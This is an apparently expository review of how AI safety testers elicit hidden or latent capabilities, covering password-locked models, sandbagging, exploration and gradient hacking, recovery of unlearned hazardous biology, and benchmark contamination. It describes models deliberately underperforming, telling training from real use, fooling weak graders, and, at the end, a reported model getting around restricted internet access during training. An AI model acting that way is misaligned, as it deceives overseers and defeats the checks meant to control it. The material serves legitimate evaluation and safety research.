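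A model that lacks knowledge may still be able to use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, because the filter had removed facts but not the general ability to read a paper and apply it. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous text in a prompt, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

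A rise in score after training may reflect neither elicitation nor teaching of the ability that testers care about. In one experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make hazardous knowledge harder to restore. Instead, fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. False documents can't teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

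### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Donoway and colleagues worked out EDL only for supervised fine-tuning, so it can't settle a dispute about reinforcement learning, the method developers use to train models to reason. In the usual version, a program checks the model's final answer and the model is rewarded if it is right.

This kind of training may be unable to create an ability from nothing, because it works by making the model's successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, there are no successes to reinforce. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, for example, will fail eight attempts in a row more than 99% of the time.

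*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways to reason. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The trained models tended to do better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and could overtake them when given a great many attempts. The paper concluded that the base model could already produce all the reasoning the trained model uses, and that training can even narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

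An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B, because training has made its answers less varied. The average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A, so the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

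The result from Morris and colleagues is consistent with this view, since a 26-byte change has little room for new abilities. But it shows only that reinforcement learning *can* work with tiny changes on school and competition maths. A long training run that changes every weight might also teach new abilities.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) is a direct reply. Its method first uses pass@k to find the problems at the edge of what a base model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on problems near or beyond that edge, and reinforcement learning makes the new patterns of reasoning reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 with base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

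This experiment is good evidence that a training run that includes reinforcement learning can extend a model's range. It is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues, because the new reasoning seems to come from the teacher, with reinforcement learning consolidating it afterwards. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds new abilities on its own.

Both sides also use pass@256 or something like it as the boundary of what a model can do, but it is a rough one. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256 of only about 2.5%, so it would usually count as unable to solve it. Training could make that rare success common and so appear to have taught a new ability. A base model could also get credit for reasoning it never did, because it can guess correctly by luck. On a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a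 model guessing at random would hit the right answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

The larger problem is that "already in the base model" is ambiguous for long tasks. If a cyberattack has 100 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, the model's chance of completing the attack is about one in 10³⁰, and no attacker can make that many attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it completes the attack about 37% of the time. This could be described as making existing abilities more reliable, since the model could already do every step, or as creating the ability to carry out the attack. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the second is more useful to someone defending a network.

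Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* similarly treats post-training as elicitation while denying that its effects are superficial.

As of 2026, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues on the fairly narrow claim that ordinary reinforcement learning on short problems with checkable answers mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already occasionally do. Adding a teacher can extend the model's range, but it is still unclear whether very long runs on long tasks can extend it without a teacher. Testers don't have to wait for the answer, because a model that goes from succeeding once in a thousand attempts to nine times in ten can become dangerous whichever side is right.

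### When the difference should change a decision

When assessing misuse by people who can train the model, its capabilities include whatever those people can afford to teach it. If $60,000 of fine-tuning on public laboratory protocols gives a model a skill it never had, a criminal group with the weights and $200,000 can obtain that skill. A developer about to publish the weights therefore can't dismiss the risk on the grounds that the skill was new to the model.

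The distinction still helps testers estimate what an attacker would need. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while the barrier to teaching an absent one is higher and more predictable. O'Brien and colleagues needed only Wikipedia to restore what circuit breaking had suppressed, but an attacker who wants to teach a model something it lacks needs data that contains it. If testers paid virologists to write that data, their result applies to an organisation that could do the same, but not to a student working alone.

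The difference matters more for a service whose customers can't train the model. A clever prompt may bring out a latent ability at any time after release, but it can't bring out facts the model never learned unless the user supplies them or the model can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find those facts with a search tool gains less from having the model find them, though a novice may still need help to understand and apply them.

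The difference matters most when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose the developer who worries that a model will plant backdoors in its software also thinks the model may be hiding how well it could do so. Models can hide abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained some to do a task properly only when the prompt contains a password. If training on a few examples sharply raises the model's score, the developer should assume that the model could have done the task all along. If the score rises slowly over hundreds of millions of tokens, the model was probably not hiding much, and the developer has less reason to fear the version it uses.

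Testers can also answer the virology objection by training an older model, whose weights are already public, on the same billion tokens. If the older model scores the same, anyone could already have built what the testers built, and releasing the new model adds little risk. Restricting access to the most hazardous papers might then do more good than restricting the model. If only the new model reaches the dangerous score, the papers weren't enough to produce that score, and the developer can't blame the result on the training.

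## How much training recovers an ability the model already has?

Suppose testers fine-tune a model on 50 examples of troubleshooting failed virus experiments, and its score rises from 20% to 45%. They can't tell whether 45% is the model's limit or whether better training would have raised it to 80%, because nobody knows the model's true score. Researchers address this by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and keeping a key that restores it. They measure the true score with the key, then test how close an elicitation method gets without it. If a model scores 10% without the key and 80% with it, and training raises the score without the key to 73%, the training has recovered 90% of the gap.

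### An ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models from the DeepSeek and Mistral families to give good answers only when the prompt contained a password. Otherwise, the models were trained to imitate a much weaker model, usually the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. Most of the training prompts without it contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the models had to learn the right one.

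The main experiments covered four tasks: writing programs, solving competition maths problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection covering many academic subjects. To imitate a tester without the password, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on one set of problems and scored them on another set used only for scoring.

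They counted a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. This definition excludes anything a model could do only after further training, so the experiments test whether fine-tuning recovers abilities that a prompt could have brought out.

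### How many demonstrations it took

On the tasks with long answers, training for many passes on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers require fewer demonstrations because a whole program or worked solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

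The demonstrations didn't have to cover everything on the test. When the researchers locked one model on both programming and maths, demonstrations from either subject also raised its score on the other. Within maths, demonstrations from one topic or level of difficulty worked as well as a mixture. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent. Demonstrations from one subject often helped on others even when each subject had its own password, though these separate locks were weaker to begin with. A tester with good demonstrations for only some hazardous tasks may therefore recover a hidden ability on others.

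Weak demonstrations were a much bigger problem than scarce ones. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and less able model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their score with the password, however many answers they trained on. Even training on the reference answers for the fault-finding task left a large gap, because the hidden ability came from a model that reinforcement learning had made better at the task than imitating those answers could. Training on that model's own answers almost closed the gap.

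Greenblatt and colleagues point out a weakness in a test Anthropic ran on Claude 3. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so a low score could reflect the earlier model's limits.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, without any demonstrations. In one version, they had the locked model write 640 answers, kept the best 64, trained the model on those, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and fault-finding. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at maths, and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Training first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped.

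### Harder locks and easier questions

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover by adding circuit breaking to some password-locked models. A missing password then changed the model's internal processing as well as its answers. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on programming.

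Steering failed on both. Steering changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, without changing its weights. The failed attempts added a fixed amount in a chosen direction. Le and colleagues instead set the activations along that direction to the value they have when the model answers honestly. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the activations were moved about 61% of the way from their locked value to their honest one, and then jumped, so a smaller change would have left accuracy low. Their method recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on another.

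The method is awkward to use because testers need a few examples of the model answering honestly to find the right value. The researchers could get these with the password. Without the password, they recovered only about 28% of a hidden ability to answer questions about hazardous subjects.

Fine-tuning worked well on eleven password-locked models that Le and colleagues built themselves, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, it recovered on average between 90% and 103% of the gap between the models' scores without the password and with it. A figure above 100% means that the fine-tuned model did slightly better than it had with the password.

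A little fine-tuning failed, though, on a circuit-broken model built to match the design in *The Elicitation Game*, recovering at most 19%. The model hadn't lost the ability or the knowledge behind it, since it scored within four points of its ceiling when given the password. This is an important exception to the rule that a little fine-tuning is enough.

The scoring method can also mislead testers. On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was 35%. A model that can choose the right letter but can't write a usable paragraph is little help to someone who needs guidance through a long laboratory procedure.

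A later experiment shows how unreliable training on very few examples can be. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-32B in its prompt to underperform, then fine-tuned it on four correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Over five runs, its average score on a school science test was 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so a single run could have given a score far from that average. Training on more demonstrations reduced the variation.

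They also tried to unlock the models from *The Elicitation Game*. Fine-tuning all the weights of the two password-locked Mistral models gave average scores of 28% and 18%, while putting five correctly answered questions in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. On the circuit-broken versions, the same prompt gave 27% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Fine-tuning reached 58% on one of these and 29% on the other.

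These results seem less contradictory given that unlocking MMLU performance took a few hundred demonstrations. A handful of answer letters gives a model very little to learn from, so a failed attempt with that few is weak evidence about its ability. But the circuit-broken models show that the type of lock also matters, and that two models locked by the same method can respond quite differently. A tester would do well to try both prompting and fine-tuning, run the training several times, and keep the best result.

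### Training as a stand-in for prompts nobody has found

A company that keeps its model's weights private still has to worry about jailbreaks that users discover after release. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether altering a model directly gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt could make it do. They compare this to designing a building to bear several times its expected load.

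They used eight methods of unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge, to target hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Including one model from other researchers, they had 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five methods of finding effective prompts and six methods of altering the model's activations or weights. They designed each attack to work on any question, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge and not an attack that simply forced a particular answer.

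On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompt. On 60 models, fine-tuning also did at least as well as AISI's private prompting methods, which most of the research team couldn't see. Fine-tuning therefore gives a good cautious estimate of ability for most models, but the five exceptions mean testers can't treat it as a guaranteed upper limit.

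Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking, came out as the best of the eight unlearning methods. These are its scores on WMDP-Bio, the same multiple-choice test of hazardous biology that O'Brien and colleagues used:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% |
| After unlearning | 26% |
| After unlearning, with the best prompting attack | 28% |
| After unlearning, with the best alteration of activations or weights | 66% |

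A tester using only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but very little training brought it back. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One method was much more resistant, but it badly reduced the model's fluency.

The training material included some biology papers, so the attacks might have taught the models something new. That probably explains little of the recovery, since even 10,000 training steps did not undo the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Che and colleagues studied only models derived from one 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models may behave differently.

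### Why a few examples should be enough

Josh Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, suggests why so little training can work. A model that sandbags has to take the extra step of recognising that it is being tested and then answering badly. If leaving out that step brings its answers closer to the demonstrations, training will probably remove it. "Don't underperform" is a simple change, much like "don't refuse", which models learn from very few examples. A model that doesn't know virology can't learn it through a similarly simple change. This fits the evidence that a small number of trained parameters, or a few bits of information, can unlock an ability a model already has.

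The argument requires the model to underperform during training as well as on the test, since otherwise the training has nothing to correct. The training must also penalise underperformance. In supervised fine-tuning, this requires demonstrations as good as the model's best work, because a model that perfectly imitates worse ones will still be underperforming. In reinforcement learning, the grader must be able to tell the model's best work from passable work.

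Training also requires enough examples. Clymer notes that good demonstrations are expensive, and that if a model underperforms on only a few tasks out of many, training might penalize it very little for continuing to do so. If one of those tasks is the dangerous one, the average score will not show the problem.

Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) argues that a tester who does no fine-tuning must assume the model isn't gaming the test at all, because nothing stops a model that is trying to look weak from choosing wrong answers.

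Reinforcement learning can recover an ability the model is hiding only if the model sometimes succeeds at the task during training. A model could prevent this by deliberately failing every time, which Hubinger and others call exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* later reported on models trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning on examples from the same pool as the test questions needs a weaker assumption, because the demonstrations supply the successful attempts. To hide an ability, the model would have to make the training itself fail, which is known as gradient hacking. Hubinger thought this would take such detailed knowledge of how training changes the model that testers could probably trust the method until models were well beyond human ability. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation* also concludes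 that it would be hard for current models, based on research into making models resist tampering.

Clymer worries more about what he calls "boring failures", such as poor demonstrations or too few of them, than about a model interfering with its own training. The experiments so far support that priority, since weak teachers and small samples have repeatedly led to low scores without such interference.

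### When the model is better than its teachers

Human demonstrations become less useful as models overtake the people who write them. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores far above experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so training it to imitate demonstrations that experts wrote under test conditions might make it worse. Experts can do better with more time, and Clymer suggests that a person could spend a week on something a model produces in five minutes. But that makes each demonstration very expensive, and as models improve, even a week will eventually be too short.

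A model's best approach may be one that people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to work like the experts could remove a habit that suits it.

Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own approach, but a grader weaker than the model may reward convincing but wrong answers. More training then makes the model better at convincing the grader. Some abilities may be hard to elicit by training at all. For example, if a future model could learn on the job for a month, training it over periods that long might be impractical, so developers couldn't easily train away underperformance on that kind of learning.

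Hubinger suggested combining the two methods, first training the model on weak demonstrations so that it starts to make real attempts, and then using reinforcement learning to improve them. Ryd and colleagues tested this in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases, then tried to recover its real performance in maths, science and programming. As teachers they had the weaker GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, along with ten examples they had verified as correct. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* gives the results:

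| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on ten verified examples | 83–99% |
| Supervised, on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised, on Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 40% in maths |
| Reinforcement learning alone, with a weak grader | almost no improvement in maths |
| Supervised on weak answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1 8B |

The supervised stage seems to break the model's habit of answering wrongly, so that reinforcement learning has correct answers to build on. Without that stage, the model learned to fool the grader. The ten verified examples worked very well for so few, which agrees with the password experiments on long answers. But somebody must be able to verify those ten answers, which may be the main difficulty when a model is far more capable than its testers.

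The combined method also failed when the model could tell training from real use, because it could answer well during training and go back to underperforming afterwards. With Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. Testers who train a model in one setting and score it in an obviously different one could therefore miss much of its ability, even if the training appears to go well.

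### Do artificial locks resemble natural failures?

Researchers deliberately made every model in these experiments underperform. A password lock may be just a simple rule added to an intact ability, while a natural failure could have many causes and vary with the context. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do during the test. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they trained the hidden behaviour specifically to be good at the task, which may have made it easier to elicit than a natural ability.

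They checked part of this objection with models of only 18 million parameters, which learned to apply sequences of simple functions to a few digits. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later, but the number was still small. Another check used a model with no password that did well on maths problems in English but badly on the same kind of problem in Spanish with differently written formulas. A few good answers in the second format were enough to fix this.

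Le and colleagues came closer to a natural case by using reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. For multiple-choice answers, their steering method worked as well on these models as on password-locked ones. But when they trained a model the same way on freely written answers, steering failed in three of four usable runs. A steering direction that unlocked a model prompted to underperform also did nothing for a password-locked one, so elicitation that works on one form of underperformance can fail on another.

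The objection applies most to the exact numbers. One demonstration was enough to unlock a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024, but that is no reason to expect it would be enough for a current frontier model. The largest model in any of these experiments, gpt-oss-120b, is far less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra. The objection applies less to the general finding that good demonstrations recover much more than poor ones, because that finding held for different models, tasks and ways of hiding an ability.

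Clymer argues that if elicitation works on a varied set of artificial cases, and there is a good theory of why it should, the cases needn't closely resemble natural ones. The circuit-broken models count against this, since fine-tuning recovered little from some of them even though the ability was intact. However, their designers meant them to resist elicitation, and a model that fails only because of a test's format is unlikely to resist fine-tuning as strongly. A tester can therefore put more weight on a large gain from a few examples than on the lack of such a gain.

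Artificial locks have another limit, which better designs can't remove. Researchers can hide only abilities they can already elicit, because they need the true score for comparison. If a model has an ability that nobody has yet found a way to elicit, researchers can't check how much of it a test has missed.

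## Should the model be trained on the task it will be tested on?

Researchers who unlocked password-locked models mostly trained them on the same kind of problem they later used for scoring. A tester who wants to know whether a model can fix failed virus experiments could likewise fine-tune it on some troubleshooting questions and score it on others from the same pool. Testers who use this method, called in-distribution training, are unlikely to miss a hidden ability, but they can easily teach the model an ability it didn't have.

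### The case for training on the same kind of task

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 troubleshooting questions, shuffles them, trains the model on half and scores it on the other half. The questions themselves don't show which half they belong to. If the model would sandbag on the scoring questions, it should also sandbag on the training questions, where training can correct it. Josh Clymer argues in a post for Redwood Research that, with enough questions, sandbagging will probably appear in both sets or in neither. The same reasoning applies to unintentional causes of a low score, such as a habit of giving up early.

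A model may also do badly because it is unfamiliar with a test's format. Wang and Heckel (2026) measured this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, using clinical cases in which a model reads a patient's history, examination findings and test results and names the diagnosis. Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, and 42.3% after training to familiarize it with the task. A medical model from the same family rose from 69.4% to 86%.

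This training could have taught the models very little medicine. It began with reinforcement learning on a single case with a known diagnosis, then continued on the test's own cases without the answers. The models answered each case many times, and the training rewarded the answer they gave most often. Training on the test questions could still have inflated the scores, so Wang and Heckel checked for this on a maths test by training models on 250 questions and scoring them on another 250. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

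Rewarding the most common answer can reinforce a wrong one. When the researchers left out the single worked case, one small model diagnosed appendicitis 99.93% of the time. A model that sandbagged by consistently giving the same wrong answer would also be rewarded. The method therefore helps with an unfamiliar format but gives little protection against a model that is hiding an ability.

### The case against

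Clymer gives an example of training that proves almost nothing. A developer wants to know whether a model could evade safety testing by behaving well until the year 2024 appears in its prompt. The developer trains the model to do this, and it succeeds. But even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn the same behaviour. The result shows that the model can learn the behaviour, but not whether it could have devised such a plan itself.

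Measuring how much training the model needed doesn't help much in a case like this, because "misbehave when you see 2024" is so simple that a few examples would teach it to almost any model.

The developer could instead train the model on other ways of evading tests and keep the 2024 task for scoring. A success would then be much harder to dismiss as an ability the training had taught. But if the model failed, it might still be sandbagging on the kind of task in the test, which the training didn't cover.

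A similar problem arises in *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from experience on business tasks. Each of its 24 groups has five training tasks and five held-out ones. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an agent may just reuse a template, and if they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement shows only that the agent had nothing useful to learn from. *GDPevo* therefore spreads basic rules across the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test. It also specifies which parts of the test the training prepared the agent for.

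Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could borrow this design. For example, they could train a model separately on spotting contaminated samples and on reading instrument logs, then test it on a failed experiment that requires both. Because the training would leave out the combined task, it would not correct a model that sandbagged only on that task, but such a model would have to be more selective.

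A model may be able to tell training from testing even when the questions come from the same pool. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to continue answers written by someone else, but in the test it continues its own. Clymer quotes the researcher Fabien Roger's warning that a model able to recognise its own writing could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still underperform when writing alone. Testers can make this harder by inserting human-written passages at irregular points in the model's answers, so it can't predict who will write the next words. They can also use reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts.

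### Ten hazardous tasks, split five and five

The argument for in-distribution training depends on having many tasks, and hazardous ones are scarce. In another of Clymer's examples, a developer has ten hazardous tasks, including colluding with another AI system and evading a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The developer trains the model on five chosen at random and scores it on the other five. The collusion task is in the scoring set, and the model does badly on it.

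The developer can't conclude that the model is unable to collude. It may be sandbagging on that task alone, which would make sense for a model with something to hide, because collusion is especially useful strategically. If a model sandbags on *k* of the ten tasks, the chance that all of them land in the scoring set, out of reach of training, is

$$P=\binom{10-k}{5}\Big/\binom{10}{5}$$

| Tasks on which the model sandbags | Chance that training includes none of them |
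|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

A random split therefore works well against widespread sandbagging but badly against selective sandbagging. If the model sandbags only on collusion, swapping the training and scoring sets and repeating the experiment doesn't help, because the model is never trained on collusion before being scored on it.

If ten of 1,000 tasks involve collusion, a random half has only about a one in 1,000 chance of containing none of them. But few developers have 1,000 realistic hazardous tasks. Clymer advises asking directly whether the model might sandbag in training, instead of relying on the random split. A tester could write several tasks for each hazardous ability, divide them between the training and test sets, and report a separate score for each ability. This ensures that the training set includes collusion tasks, but training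 on them could teach the model how to collude.

### Giving every model the same training

AI companies already prepare their models for popular tests, some much more than others. They may include practice questions in the original training data, or choose that data by how much it improves test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's actual questions. They propose giving every model the same task training before comparing them.

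They tried this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computing, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and by 19 on GSM8K, a school maths test. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 maths problems, the newer models' advantage disappeared.

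The newer models might have memorised MMLU answers, so the researchers tried two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Normally the model doesn't see the possible answers to these together, and the tester checks which one it considers most probable. In that format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, a large gap appeared:

| Test | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal training |
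|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Memorised answers can't easily explain a gap that appears in one question format and disappears in another. The newer models were mostly better at multiple choice, and didn't necessarily know more. The multiple-choice training material came from other benchmarks' training sets, not from MMLU. Wang and Heckel point out that it consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, whereas MMLU tests general knowledge. Testers may therefore be able to familiarise a model with a format without teaching it much of the hazardous subject.

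The maths result is harder to interpret because the training used about 200 million tokens, enough to have taught the older models some new mathematics. Their improvement therefore doesn't show that they had the ability before the training.

Without task training, all the models in one older family, Pythia, scored no better than chance. With it, they followed nearly the same trend as two other families, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. A tester who looked only at the original scores could have badly underestimated how well Pythia models could do after task training. Across all 56 models, those that used more computing in their original training still scored higher after equal task training. This is further evidence against the objection that any model would pass with enough training.

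Task training can also reveal an ability in smaller models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models normally start to score above chance on MMLU at about the size of Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters. After training on 64,000 examples, models started to score above chance at about 410 million parameters. A developer might use the same approach to get an early warning of a hazardous ability before training a much larger model.

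Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples, and then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after, so the average share of pairs on which two benchmarks agreed rose from about 76% to about 88%.

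The researchers excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The agreement might have been lower with those included. But it is less likely that fine-tuning simply created the agreement, because base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before any task training also tended to do better on the benchmarks afterwards.

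Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's performance as released from its potential, which is what it can achieve after adaptation. Potential matters more when the reference actor can train the model than when the actor can only prompt it.

Developers still can't tell from a fair ranking whether a model is dangerous. A danger threshold concerns the best score a given model can reach, and a training recipe that treats every model equally may suit some of them badly. The choice of data also matters a great deal. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on a maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Testers comparing a new model with an older public one should therefore use the same data for both, but those trying to find the new model's limit should try several sources.

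Wang and Heckel also used their method to compare base models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published figures, the fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model beat the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost vanished once every version had the same preparation. A version trained on the answers of a much stronger model, DeepSeek R1, kept its lead. This fits earlier evidence that a capable teacher can add abilities that ordinary reinforcement learning does not.

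### Keeping the final questions out of reach

In-distribution training works only if the questions used for scoring are kept out of training. If the model trains on the test answers, a high score may show only that it memorized them. *Best Practice*, guidance published in 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing a test into three sets with no items in common. The network represents nine countries and the European Union.

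| Set | Use | Suggested size |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Trying things out by hand and reading the answers | 2–5 items |
| Tuning | Improving prompts, settings and other elicitation choices | 70–80% of items |
| Evaluation | The final reported score | 20–30% of items |

Testers should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. The guidance describes failing to separate the tuning and evaluation data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It mainly covers prompts and settings, but by the same logic, any questions used for fine-tuning belong in the tuning set.

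The proportions are only a rule of thumb, and according to the guidance, the number of items usually matters more. Suppose a virology test has 200 questions, and the tester uses four for exploring, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. If the model gets 57% of those 46 right, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 points, so the tester can't tell whether the model's true score is above or below a danger threshold of 60%. If 50 questions are enough for tuning, 146 remain for scoring and the margin falls to about ±8 points.

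Testers who train several versions of a model should use the tuning set to choose the best one, then score that version once on the evaluation set. If they score 20 versions on the evaluation set and report the highest score, some of that score will be luck.

Information can leak between the training and test sets even if no question appears in both. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews several ways this happens. Questions from the same source, such as one laboratory paper, can end up in both sets. A search for identical text misses paraphrases and may miss near-duplicates. Repeatedly scoring models on the same held-out set also leaks information, because each result guides the next attempt.

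A proper check therefore needs more than a search for matching text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million possible pairs. The checks covered identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks with the same meaning in different words.

Testers can check their own fine-tuning data for overlap with the test, but usually not the data a company used to train the model originally. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most models have no public figures on this overlap, and outsiders can't calculate it without access to the training data. The safest course is to write new questions and keep them private.

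### What a pass or a failure proves

How much a result proves depends on how close the training was to the test. Suppose the test consists of written questions about failed virus experiments. The tester could train the model on any of four kinds of material, from the closest to the furthest away:

| Training material | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Same items:** the test's own questions and answers | It can remember answers, which proves nothing about the ability | The training probably didn't work |
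| **Same format:** other written questions about failed virus experiments | It can do the task after this much training, but may have only just learned how | This is the best evidence that it lacks the ability, if the training was good and covered every kind of question |
| **Same skill:** finding the mistakes in notebooks from failed virus experiments | It can use the skill in a form it hasn't practised, so it isn't just copying a template | The format may have confused it, or it may be sandbagging only on the test |
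| **Neighbouring skill:** fixing failed experiments with yeast | It probably had most of the ability already | This proves very little, because the training may not have carried over |

When the training material is less similar to the test, a pass is stronger evidence that the model already had the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that the model lacked it.

A tester can therefore start by training the model on a neighbouring skill and move closer to the test task only if the model fails. If the model passes a virology test after training on yeast experiments, the developer can hardly claim that the testers taught it virology. If it fails, the tester has to go at least as far as training it on tasks in the test's format before concluding that it can't do the task. OpenAI used same-format training material when it split a collection of hacking challenges into a training set and a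 scoring set.

A model may fail the test after training on a neighbouring skill and then on the tested skill, but pass after training on the test's format. Either the last stage taught it the ability, or it removed sandbagging that the earlier stages had missed. A sharp improvement after a few examples suggests sandbagging, unless the task is as simple as the 2024 trigger.

If the model still fails the test after training on the same format, the tester should check whether it can answer the questions it was trained on. If it can't, the training probably didn't work, and the low test score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

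## How can a test match the pressure of real training?

A developer can accidentally give a model a hazardous ability. Suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks, on a computer with restricted internet access, and rewards it for finishing each task. Occasionally the model can finish sooner by getting around the restriction and downloading an answer. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that a model tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes (attempts at a task) and succeeded in about 0.01%. At that rate, a run of 10 million episodes would include about 1,000 successes. The developer needs to know whether rewarding those successes could make the model good at breaking out of restricted systems in general.

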